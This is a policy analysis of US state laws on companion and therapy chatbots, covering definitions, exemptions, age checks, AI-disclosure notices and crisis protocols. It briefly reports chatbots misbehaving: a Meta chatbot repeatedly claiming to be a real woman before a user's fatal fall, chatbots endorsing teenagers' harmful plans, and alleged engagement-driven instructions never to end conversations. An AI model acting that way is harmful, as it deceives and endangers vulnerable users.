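All of the six bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have helped Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone, and carefully worded when an operator had to treat a user as a minor. Four of the six became law. Arizona's governor vetoed the bill there, and Nebraska enacted its chatbot law under a different bill number.

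Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was consistent about what it wanted when discussing individual provisions with lawmakers. Similar wording alone does not prove that a company wrote a bill, since legislators often copy from one another, as New York did from California. The shared exemptions are more suspicious because Oregon's law lacked them.

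Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for federal rules requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not sentient and to direct users to help when they ask about self-harm. It also supports a ban on "gamified rewards", similar to the rule that California removed from SB 243.

Industry's best argument for the narrower bills was about privacy. Bagchi said a company cannot verify that someone is a minor without invading that person's privacy, so a law that punishes it for failing to identify a child pushes it to collect more data about everyone. Child-safety groups answered that the narrower bills would let companies ignore strong signs that a user was young, and that an attorney general with a small staff could not enforce the law alone.

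Some advocates preferred no law to a weak one. Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, testified against Colorado's bill. In Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, an advocate who testified alongside her called the bill "worse than doing nothing". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would believe they had solved the problem and move on. That could still happen in some states, but legislators in California and New York followed a modest first law with a much stricter one within eighteen months.

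## Which chatbots and which users the laws cover

These laws apply to an operator only if its chatbot fits the state's definition, and most of the stricter duties cover only users under 18. The definitions in California, Colorado and New York now cover nearly every chatbot that people are likely to confide in. The age-based rules are harder to apply because an operator usually can't tell how old a user is. They also don't protect adults, who were most of the people in the first suits against OpenAI.

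### Three ways to define a companion

California's second law, SB 1119, keeps SB 243's test of whether a system can give human-like replies and meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that a general-purpose chatbot can qualify if it recalls past conversations and can meet a user's social needs on request.

Neither law defines "social needs", so courts will have to. Whether a chatbot has a memory feature is easier to check. An operator that removed the feature might argue that its chatbot could no longer sustain a relationship, which gives companies a small reason to drop one of the features the plaintiffs blame.

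The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers any AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". Tobey and colleagues found similar wording in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. This wording can cover even a chatbot that keeps no memory of past conversations.

The word "primarily" is difficult to interpret because a company could say that its assistant primarily answers questions and writes code, and that conversation is only how people use it. NetChoice, a technology trade association, has asked Colorado to confirm that the definition excludes general-purpose productivity tools, because the law is mainly aimed at companion-style services. But people who use chatbots for emotional support mostly use general-purpose assistants. If Colorado read the exclusion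 broadly, the law would not cover the kind of product Adam Raine used.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the widest definition. It covers any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, even if the replies are not human-like. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected, apparently correctly, that an earlier version with the same core wording covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

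### A companion app, an assistant and a shop's service bot

The differences are easiest to see in how the laws treat an app such as Replika, an assistant with persistent memory such as ChatGPT, and a chatbot that handles returns for an online shop.

| Product | California | Colorado | New York's second law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Assistant with memory | Very probably covered | Covered, unless "primarily" excludes it | Covered |
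| Shop's service bot | Exempt if customer service is its only use | Exempt if designed mainly for customer service | Exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics |

The shop's bot is the hardest case because it often runs on the same kind of model as the other two, with a few paragraphs of instructions about parcels and refunds. The California Legislature exempted bots "used only for customer service" and certain other business purposes. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that many bots mostly serve customers but could also meet a user's social needs, which might bring them back under the law.

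New York's exemption is stricter because the shop's bot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A language model can respond to almost anything, and instructions to stay on topic sometimes fail. If a customer persuades the returns bot to write a poem, the shop would struggle to show that the bot meets this requirement. To be safe, the shop would need to add a filter that blocks unrelated messages or replace the model with a menu of buttons.

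Colorado is more lenient toward retail chatbots. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), an April version of the bill, already exempted any program designed primarily to help with shopping, returns or customer service, even if customers could lead it onto other topics. Chatbots with other narrow uses need a separate exemption. In draft rules of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed treating a chatbot as limited to a "narrow and discrete topic" if it completes a bounded task, such as reporting on an order, answering a billing question or booking an appointment, and cannot produce sexual content or hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm. The second condition makes it harder for a company to claim this exemption for a companion chatbot.

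### What the exemptions leave out

The exemptions for video games vary widely. California exempts a chatbot inside a game if it cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum explained. Colorado exempts one that talks only about the game. New York has no exemption for games, and its list of unsafe features includes replies suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional character who is human or alive. If a generative model wrote the lines for a wizard in a fantasy game, the wizard would break that rule by telling a 12-year-old about his childhood. No lawsuit described so far involves such a case, and regulations from New York's attorney general, which the law allows, may be the simplest fix.

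Some exemptions depend on who provides the chatbot. SB 1119 does not apply to a college that offers a chatbot only for educational use, or to an employer that offers one only to its staff for work. Hawaii has no exemption for business chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues, but its definition is so narrow that few of them would meet it.

Chatbots built into other software are more contested, since Google and Meta both add them to services that people already use. In May 2026, a Colorado Senate committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which exempts a feature within another program if it is not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. The exemption does not cover features of social media platforms, so Meta could not use it for a chatbot inside Instagram. It is also partly circular, because the feature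 must not be a "conversational artificial intelligence service", a term that the exemption helps to define.

Colorado's draft rules make it easier to judge what a product is "designed" to do, because they list things an outsider can check: whether users can give the chatbot a name, gender, avatar or backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether the developer failed to address sycophancy. A company would find it hard to claim that it never intended companionship if its settings let users choose a girlfriend. Hawaii and Georgia, whose laws also depend on design, could use a similar list.

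These rules may still change. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked in its July comments for a clearer explanation of the "narrow and discrete topic" exemption, and the state issued a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before they took effect on January 1, 2027. He asked for at least twelve months to comply. The state had offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations".

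### When an operator must find out a user's age

Most of the twelve states' laws protect minors only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. This standard avoids collecting data about every user, but it rewards operators for not checking ages. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth year may get the adult version, and her parents would have to show that the company had reason to doubt the date.

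Colorado and Georgia go further and require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia limits this duty according to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Age doesn't matter under New York's first law or Rhode Island's because neither has special duties toward minors.

California used to require actual knowledge too. Under SB 1119, an operator must instead determine each user's age or give every user the protections for children. Under the second option, adults would get the children's time limits and disabled memory until the operator actually knew that they were over 18. Few companies that sell assistants for office work are likely to choose that option.

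An operator can also exclude children. It must then determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. This creates a strong incentive to exclude teenagers, an outcome Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064. Connecticut's law adds to this incentive by forbidding operators from offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. One proposal in Congress would require companion chatbot operators to exclude minors.

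New York's second law forbids unsafe features for any user unless the operator has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a "covered minor." A separate section defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is under 18, which on its own would resemble the older, weaker standard. Under the two sections together, an operator that has not checked a user's age must treat that user as a child, and it can avoid checking only by removing the unsafe features for everybody.

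Until the attorney general's detailed rules on age assurance are in force, New York operators may use any reasonable method that guards against evasion and keeps little data. They may accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, including one that works without a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the data after the check, LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

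### The age signal from a phone, and the web browser

In California, the main method will be a signal from the user's device. Under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, an operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request an age signal, which puts the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Once the developer has the signal, the law treats the developer as actually knowing the user's age range.

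The chatbot operator receives an age signal without seeing the user's face or passport or needing a birth date. But the signal is accurate only if the person who set up the device gave the age of whoever is using it. A parent who sets up a child's first phone will probably answer truthfully, but a child who sets up his own phone or borrows his mother's tablet may be identified as an adult.

The signal does not help if someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. Under SB 1119, operators must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Eichen and Leong write that the attorney general proposed regulations in May and was due to finish them by the end of the year. The draft allows face estimation, identity documents and cryptographic methods, but not a user's own statement of age. A 15-year-old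 might therefore be recognized as a minor in the app on her phone but have to undergo a face scan to use the same chatbot in a browser on a school laptop.

Colorado's draft would also make operators use device signals about age, but operators could not ignore strong evidence that a signal is wrong. If a user's phone indicates that she is 20 but she keeps mentioning her ninth-grade homework, the operator would have to reconsider her age. The draft accepts several other methods, including matching a live photo to an identity document and using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets someone prove she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth.

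### How often age checks go wrong

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its age estimator misclassifies 10% of the minors and 10% of the adults.

| | 100,000 minors | 900,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as minors | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Treated as adults | 10,000 | 810,000 |

If a chatbot has 100,000 users who are minors and 900,000 who are adults, and its age estimator misclassifies 10% of each group, 10,000 minors get the adult chatbot and 90,000 adults get the children's one. Half of the people labeled as minors are then adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. The operator can miss fewer minors by asking for more proof of age from, say, anyone who looks under 21. If that cut the error for minors to 2% but raised it for adults to 25%, only 2,000 minors would get through, but 225,000 adults would have to show a document or accept a child's settings.

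Age-estimation programs misclassify users of some ages more often than others. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph of a face. It found that the average error on visa photos had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. That figure can't be converted directly into the percentages above, because those depend on the users' ages. A three-year error makes no difference for a 10-year-old or a 40-year-old, but it can make a program classify a 17-year-old as an adult. Older teenagers, such as Raine, who was 16, and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, are therefore the hardest to identify as minors.

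Colorado's draft would require operators to test their age-check methods and show accuracy "in line with industry standard rates", but it doesn't give a number. A method could meet that standard and still mistake many 17-year-olds for adults if competing methods did no better. The draft is stricter about inconclusive checks, which operators could not use to justify treating someone as an adult.

### Privacy and access to chatbots

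Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed mandatory age checks because adults must give up data, and sometimes anonymity, to use a lawful service. The concern is greater for chatbots than for most websites, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. Stored identity documents can also leak. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to settle disputes about age.

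Deletion rules reduce this risk but do not remove it. Colorado's draft would limit operators to the data they need to check age, yet it would also have them keep reassessing each user's age from behaviour and the content of conversations. Operators would have to monitor adults' chats for signs that the user is a child, though many already scan chats for other reasons.

Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, proposes an alternative in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Congress would require operating systems to offer an optional "child flag", which a parent could switch on once for each device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for children. Adults would not have to do anything, and chatbot companies would not collect extra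 data.

This would be the least intrusive system, but it would protect only children whose parents switched the flag on. Parents who know little about chatbots, or who are already struggling with other problems, are the least likely to do so. California's signal keeps most of the privacy benefit without relying on parents to opt in, because the device asks everyone for an age.

Other objections concern what teenagers would lose. The trade association CCIA (2026) argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old playing games, and suggested limiting New York's second law to children under 13. A single set of rules for everyone under 18 does fit older teenagers badly. But CCIA's limit would have excluded all the teenagers whose deaths led to the law, Juliana Peralta (13), Sewell Setzer (14) and Adam Raine (16).

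Age checks are most justified when a chatbot's adult version differs most from its version for minors. If a company offers adults sexual role-play and doesn't check ages, a child can get access by entering a false birth year, so it is reasonable to require a face scan from adults who want it. The same scan achieves very little when an adult only wants help with a spreadsheet. Georgia's limit reflects this difference, and California's option of protecting everyone gives operators some room to do the same.

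### Parental controls and what parents can see

SB 1119 relies on parents as well as age checks. A parent with a linked account can change the default settings and, for a child under 16, block the chatbot. Operators must promote these controls with reminders and tutorials. From 2028, they must also test every two years whether representative samples of parents and children can find and use the safety features, which is a sensible response to the problem of unused settings. Colorado requires tools for managing a minor's privacy and account settings. New York's second law has no parental controls, so its protections do not depend on an attentive parent, and parents cannot relax them.

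Most of these controls govern how much a child uses a chatbot, and parents may know much less about what the child uses it for. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from two Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from six communities for parents, all written between January 2023 and July 2026. They used a language model to sort the posts by subject, after checking its results against human readers' results.

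| Subject of the post | Teenagers' communities | Parents' communities |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

The researchers think these differences depend on what a parent can notice. Hours of late-night chatting leave signs, and a sexual message stands out when a parent reads the log, but a complaint about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation. When parents described what they did about chatbots, 39% mentioned restricting use, 37% mentioned supervising it, and only 3% mentioned using the chatbot with their child.

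The parents and teenagers came from different families, and their Reddit posts are not a survey. A parent who has just found sexual messages is much more likely to post than one who has found nothing, which could explain part of the gap. But the results suggest that time limits suit the problem parents can already see, and that parents may not notice emotional reliance. More surveillance would not clearly be better, since a teenager who knew her mother read every message might stop asking for help. SB 1119 mostly avoids this by giving parents control of settings and reserving notices for emergencies.

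### Adults

Better age checks don't protect adults, and may make operators more confident about giving them the full product. Six of the eight people in the lawyers' petition against OpenAI were adults: Shamblin, Enneking, Ceccanti, Irwin, Madden and Brooks. California's second law would not have given any of them a time limit, a linked parent or a chatbot with its memory switched off.

Adults do have some protection. California's first law still requires a crisis protocol for every user and, in some cases, a notice that the chatbot is not human. Colorado's disclosures and crisis protocol also apply to adults. But New York's two laws may not protect an adult who becomes delusional while talking to a general-purpose assistant. The first covers users of all ages, but only on systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. The second covers nearly all chatbots but lets operators give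 verified adults every feature on the prohibited list.

Legislators had reasons to limit these protections to users under 18. Courts give states more room to protect children than to restrict what adults may read or hear, and many adults would resent a chatbot that closed after an hour. The trials described earlier found little average harm in adults, but they were too small to detect rare cases of psychosis, and most people in the published reports of chatbot-related delusions have been adults. A time limit that adults could switch off would at least interrupt an all-night conversation without restricting anyone who wanted to continue, but none of the three laws requires one.

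## Telling users that the chatbot is neither human nor a therapist

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve companion chatbot laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Some also require operators to repeat the notice every few hours. A notice is easy to add and can help people who think they are talking to a human. But many people who become attached to a chatbot already know that it is software, so reminding them may change little. Other laws prohibit chatbots from acting as therapists or claiming to be licensed ones.

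### What the notices say and when they appear

New York's first law requires operators to tell every user, "either verbally or in writing", that the user is not communicating with a human. According to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the section of state law containing the rule, operators must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though once a day is enough. They must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

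The table compares this rule with those in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), and with Oregon's rule, as described in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law and users | When the AI notice is due | How often it repeats | Break reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, everyone | Start of an interaction, at most once a day | Every three hours | No |
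| California, everyone | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | Not stated | No |
| California, known minors | Always | Every three hours | Yes |
| Oregon, everyone | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | Not stated | No |
| Oregon, known or probable minors | Always | Every three hours | Yes |
| Washington, everyone | Start of an interaction | Every three hours | No |
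| Washington, known minors or services directed to minors | Start of an interaction | Every hour | No |

California's break reminder may not last long, because SB 1119 apparently removes it on January 1, 2027.

SB 243 does not explain how to apply its "reasonable person" test, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) pointed out. Few adults would mistake ChatGPT for a person when its name is at the top of the screen, but the answer is less clear for a character with a human name, a photograph and an invented childhood. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a cautious company may show the notice to every user.

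### What an operator has to build

An operator can add the notice without retraining the model by using ordinary software to display a line of text or a pop-up. This is more reliable than instructing the model to give the notice in its replies. The operator also needs a timer that records when each session began and when the user last sent a message. Washington's law does not specify the notice's location or exact wording, according to Mondaq, so operators there can choose a design that people are likely to read.

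Stopping a chatbot from claiming to be human is harder, because that depends on what the model generates. An operator can forbid the claim in the hidden instructions, run a filter over the replies, and test each character by asking it whether it is real. The filter matters most in long conversations, where the instructions are a small part of the text the model receives.

Washington requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks directly, and from contradicting the notice that it is not human. A character therefore should not tell a user to ignore the notice. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, would have required operators to prevent these claims outright, which no operator could guarantee. Legislators also dropped the draft's requirement to warn users against relying on the chatbot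 for mental or physical medical advice.

### Sessions that a three-hour timer misses

California's rule applies to "continuing" interactions but does not define that term, and Gluck notes that it is unclear how long a pause must be to reset the clock. If an operator ends a session after 30 minutes without a message, for example, the user's next message may or may not count as the start of a new interaction.

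| Pattern of use | Total time | Three-hour reminders |
|---|---|---|
| One session from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 4 hours | 1 |
| Two sessions of 2 hours 50 minutes, with a 40-minute break | 5 hours 40 minutes | 0 |
| Twelve 20-minute sessions in a day | 4 hours | 0 |
| Two hours on one app, then two on a rival's | 4 hours | 0 |

The heaviest user in the table never gets a reminder. In Washington, a minor would see hourly notices during the longer sessions, and a minor with twelve short sessions could see the opening notice twelve times, but neither notice has to suggest a break.

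An operator could fix most of this by adding up all of a user's time over 24 hours. SB 1119 similarly sets a default limit of two hours a day for children, which the twelve-session user would reach halfway through. Time on a rival's app would still go uncounted.

Some evidence suggests that frequent use is a better warning sign than long sessions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used one several times a day, while the others typically did so several times a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in session length, a finding that the researchers contrast with the focus of current legislation.

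The survey is weak evidence about companion apps, though, because only five of the 74 respondents used chatbots for companionship. Many described relying on them for schoolwork, decisions or planning. The respondents also tended to disagree with the statements that existing questionnaires use to measure dependence.

### Whether users think the chatbot is human

Some users believe a chatbot that claims to be human. In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive impairment, who fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. In a case like this, a rule against chatbots claiming to be human would do more good than a notice at the start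 of the chat.

Most research describes people who know the chatbot is not human. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that users attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial.

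*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot cannot care about anyone and feeling connected to it anyway. Harvard's D3 Institute describes a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member.

Telling users that a chatbot is not human does not settle whether it has feelings, and some users are unsure about that. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, about half of the Replika users believed that their companion had genuine humanlike qualities. Others expressed love for it but were not ready to believe that it had thoughts and emotions. Rules against chatbots claiming to have feelings are more relevant to these users. New York's second law, for example, bans suggesting to a minor that a chatbot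 is a real person with emotions.

These studies show that knowing a chatbot is not human does not reliably prevent attachment to it. But they cannot show that notices never work, because they mostly describe people who kept using a chatbot. Someone who lost interest after reading a notice would be unlikely to post about the relationship on Reddit.

### The argument that reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University made the main published case against mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding in a companion chatbot tends to make people feel closer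 to it, so a reminder could strengthen their attachment by reassuring them that it is safe to say more.

The researchers also warn that a reminder could distress someone who has no other source of support. Laestadius said it may make isolated people feel "even more alone". The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to be with the chatbot.

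Their article is an opinion paper. Each step of the argument is plausible, but they did not test whether reminders cause distress. They do not oppose all reminders. They want researchers to find out when operators should send or withhold one, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want to identify the best wording.

Laws that require a notice at fixed intervals can make it appear at a bad time. New York's law still requires the notice if the three hours run out while a user is describing a bereavement. An operator could word the notice more gently, perhaps by suggesting that the user also contact a friend, as long as it makes clear that the chatbot is not human.

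### The case for notices

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores told Gothamist that people start treating AI like a human even though they know what it is, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). An opinion article in Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations that also tell users the system has clear limits.

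*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument. It reports two randomized studies in which 492 participants exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner online. The partner's answers came from a person or a language model, and the researchers varied whether they labelled the partner as human or AI. In the more emotional conversations, the model created more closeness than real people did, but only when participants believed it was human.

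So a label can change how close people feel to a chatbot. But the participants were meeting a new conversation partner, and the answers had been prepared in advance. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a notice at the start of a relationship than for a reminder three hours into a conversation with a companion someone has known for a year.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) provides more indirect support. It appears to analyse the trial described earlier, which compared a companion chatbot with word games. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Notices might weaken that effect if they made people see a chatbot as less human. However, the trial did not test notices, and people who wanted more social contact were also more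 likely to see the chatbot as humanlike.

### A trial of warnings inside the chat

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate kind of notice. They gave 45 adults who used ChatGPT or Claude heavily a browser extension in which a second AI model checked every reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and claims to have human feelings. For the first week, the extension recorded the problems without showing them. In the second week, it put a coloured label under each reply and explained any problem when the user clicked.

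The model flagged 44% of the replies in the second week, mostly for minor problems. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, and they judged that two-thirds of the warnings they assessed were helpful. Their average rating of how often chatbots were correct fell slightly, from 4.07 to 3.87 on a five-point scale. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much flattery the replies contained.

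Greater awareness did not clearly change what people did. Average scores were lower in the second week on all five questions about habits such as checking sources or seeking other viewpoints. This doesn't show that the warnings made people careless, because the questions covered different periods and no comparison group went without warnings for both weeks.

These warnings referred to a particular reply and explained what was wrong with it. A standard notice every three hours contains less information, and earlier research cited by Elangovan and colleagues found that people tend to stop noticing repeated warnings. The evidence favours a clear opening notice and a rule against chatbots claiming to be human. Operators could learn more about the periodic reminders by randomly varying their wording and timing and measuring users' distress, time online and contact with other people.

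### Three approaches to therapy chatbots

A user may know that a chatbot is software and still think it is qualified to treat depression. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first laws about this in 2025. Tobey and colleagues list Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont as states that later passed laws specifically on mental health chatbots.

| Approach | Example | Main rule | What it leaves alone |
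|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not delegate therapeutic decisions to AI | Administrative help for therapists; self-help material that does not claim to be therapy |
| Licensing claim | Tennessee | An AI system may not present itself as a licensed mental health professional | Emotional support without a false credential |
| Disclosure | Utah | A mental health chatbot must make clear that it is AI | Therapy-like conversations |

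Nevada bars companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from advertising that their AI can provide such care. Utah requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human before they first use it, when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask.

Tennessee's law took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California has a similar rule, AB 489, which Epstein Becker Green says addresses impersonation of licensed professionals. Colorado's companion chatbot law also covers dietitians and lawyers. These rules address an allegation in Megan Garcia's lawsuit that a chatbot had presented itself as a psychotherapist. They are easy to justify because no one benefits when a chatbot claims a licence it doesn't have, but a chatbot character can still lawfully give the same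 bad advice if it calls itself a wise friend.

Utah's disclosure, like other AI notices, may lower a user's trust without improving the replies. A ban goes further but may mostly affect the wrong products. A company that advertises a therapy app is an obvious target, but a general-purpose assistant can discuss panic attacks without calling the conversation therapy. After Illinois passed its law, the therapy app Ash blocked users there, the Associated Press reported in September 2025, but those users could still open ChatGPT.

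Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut's companion law, with narrow exceptions, bars operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services. This test resembles the one in California's vetoed AB 1064 and has the same difficulty, because almost any capable language model can produce something like counselling.

### How well chatbots do as therapists

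In 2025, Jared Moore, Nick Haber and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, gave language models invented patient messages suggesting conditions such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The leading models they tested responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for a group of 16 human therapists.

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, posed as troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion chatbots that year. He proposed harmful or unwise ideas 60 times, including a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. The chatbots endorsed the idea 19 times (32%), and none of the ten opposed every idea. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. Neither study measured whether real patients got better or worse.

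A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, measured its effect on symptoms. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among those who used it, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the group at risk of eating disorders. These improvements were significantly larger than those in the waiting group.

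These are large effects, but people on a waiting list get neither attention nor the expectation of treatment, so the trial could not separate the benefits of Therabot's therapy from those of having something supportive to talk to. The researchers had also trained Therabot on conversations written for the purpose, and staff monitored its messages and could step in. The result provides little evidence about a therapist character that an anonymous user created on a companion app. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described the evidence on both the harms and the therapeutic uses of general-purpose AI as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies.

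The Illinois ban would keep a chatbot like Therabot from treating patients on its own, even if it performed well in trials. Tennessee's rule would allow Therabot, but also an untested chatbot that didn't claim to be licensed. Utah's law does more to encourage testing by giving companies a legal defence against some claims if they involve licensed therapists in development, test the chatbot before and after release, and file a written safety policy with the state.

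## Detecting suicidal users and referring them to help

All twelve companion chatbot laws require operators to have a crisis protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Chatbots now handle obvious cases consistently. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that all 17 chatbots tested recommended outside help when a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Chatbots do much worse when a user reveals distress gradually or declines the help, and most of the laws have no rule for either situation.

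### How a crisis protocol works

A protocol often begins with a classifier, a small model trained on messages that people have labelled as suicidal or not. It scores each new message from 0 to 1, and the operator sets a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the software treats the message as a possible crisis. A lower threshold detects more people in danger but also flags more harmless messages, such as song lyrics and school essays about *Hamlet*.

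Once a message crosses the threshold, the software may add an instruction to the model's context window, pass the conversation to a more cautious model, or block the reply and display fixed text. The user then sees the number of a crisis line such as 988. The operator may also send the case to a human reviewer, alert a parent, or call emergency services.

Operators have been reluctant to involve the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. The company also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was.

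People also disagree about what the changed reply should do. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to end the conversation. They believe OpenAI did this to keep users engaged. A flat refusal can also do harm. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites research in which women described giving up on further help after doctors responded dismissively.

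### What the laws require

The laws all require referring suicidal users to help, but they differ on almost everything else. The table compares the two California laws with those of Hawaii and Oregon.

| Law | How the operator must detect risk | First response | If the user continues or the danger is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | "Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | A notification that refers the user to crisis services | No further duty |
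| Hawaii, Act 248 | Evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm | Reasonable efforts to refer the user to crisis services | No further duty |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Evidence-based detection of suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Contact details and a link for 988, or for a youth line if the user is under 25 | "Additional intervention" based on clinical best practices |
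| California, SB 1119 (minors only) | No method specified | Timely support within the service and a clear referral | An alert to a linked parent, or a direct connection to a crisis line |

Tobey and colleagues write that Hawaii's law is the only one besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice. But California's SB 243 already had nearly the same wording in its section on annual reports. None of these laws defines "evidence-based", so an operator could plausibly claim to comply by using either a clinical questionnaire or a classifier that scans ordinary messages. The validated questionnaires that clinicians use for suicidal thoughts, such as the Columbia scale, ask patients direct questions. A classifier works differently and needs its own evidence of accuracy.

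The Hawaii State Legislature added a rule that operators must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from passing as a human when a user is seeking or receiving crisis help.

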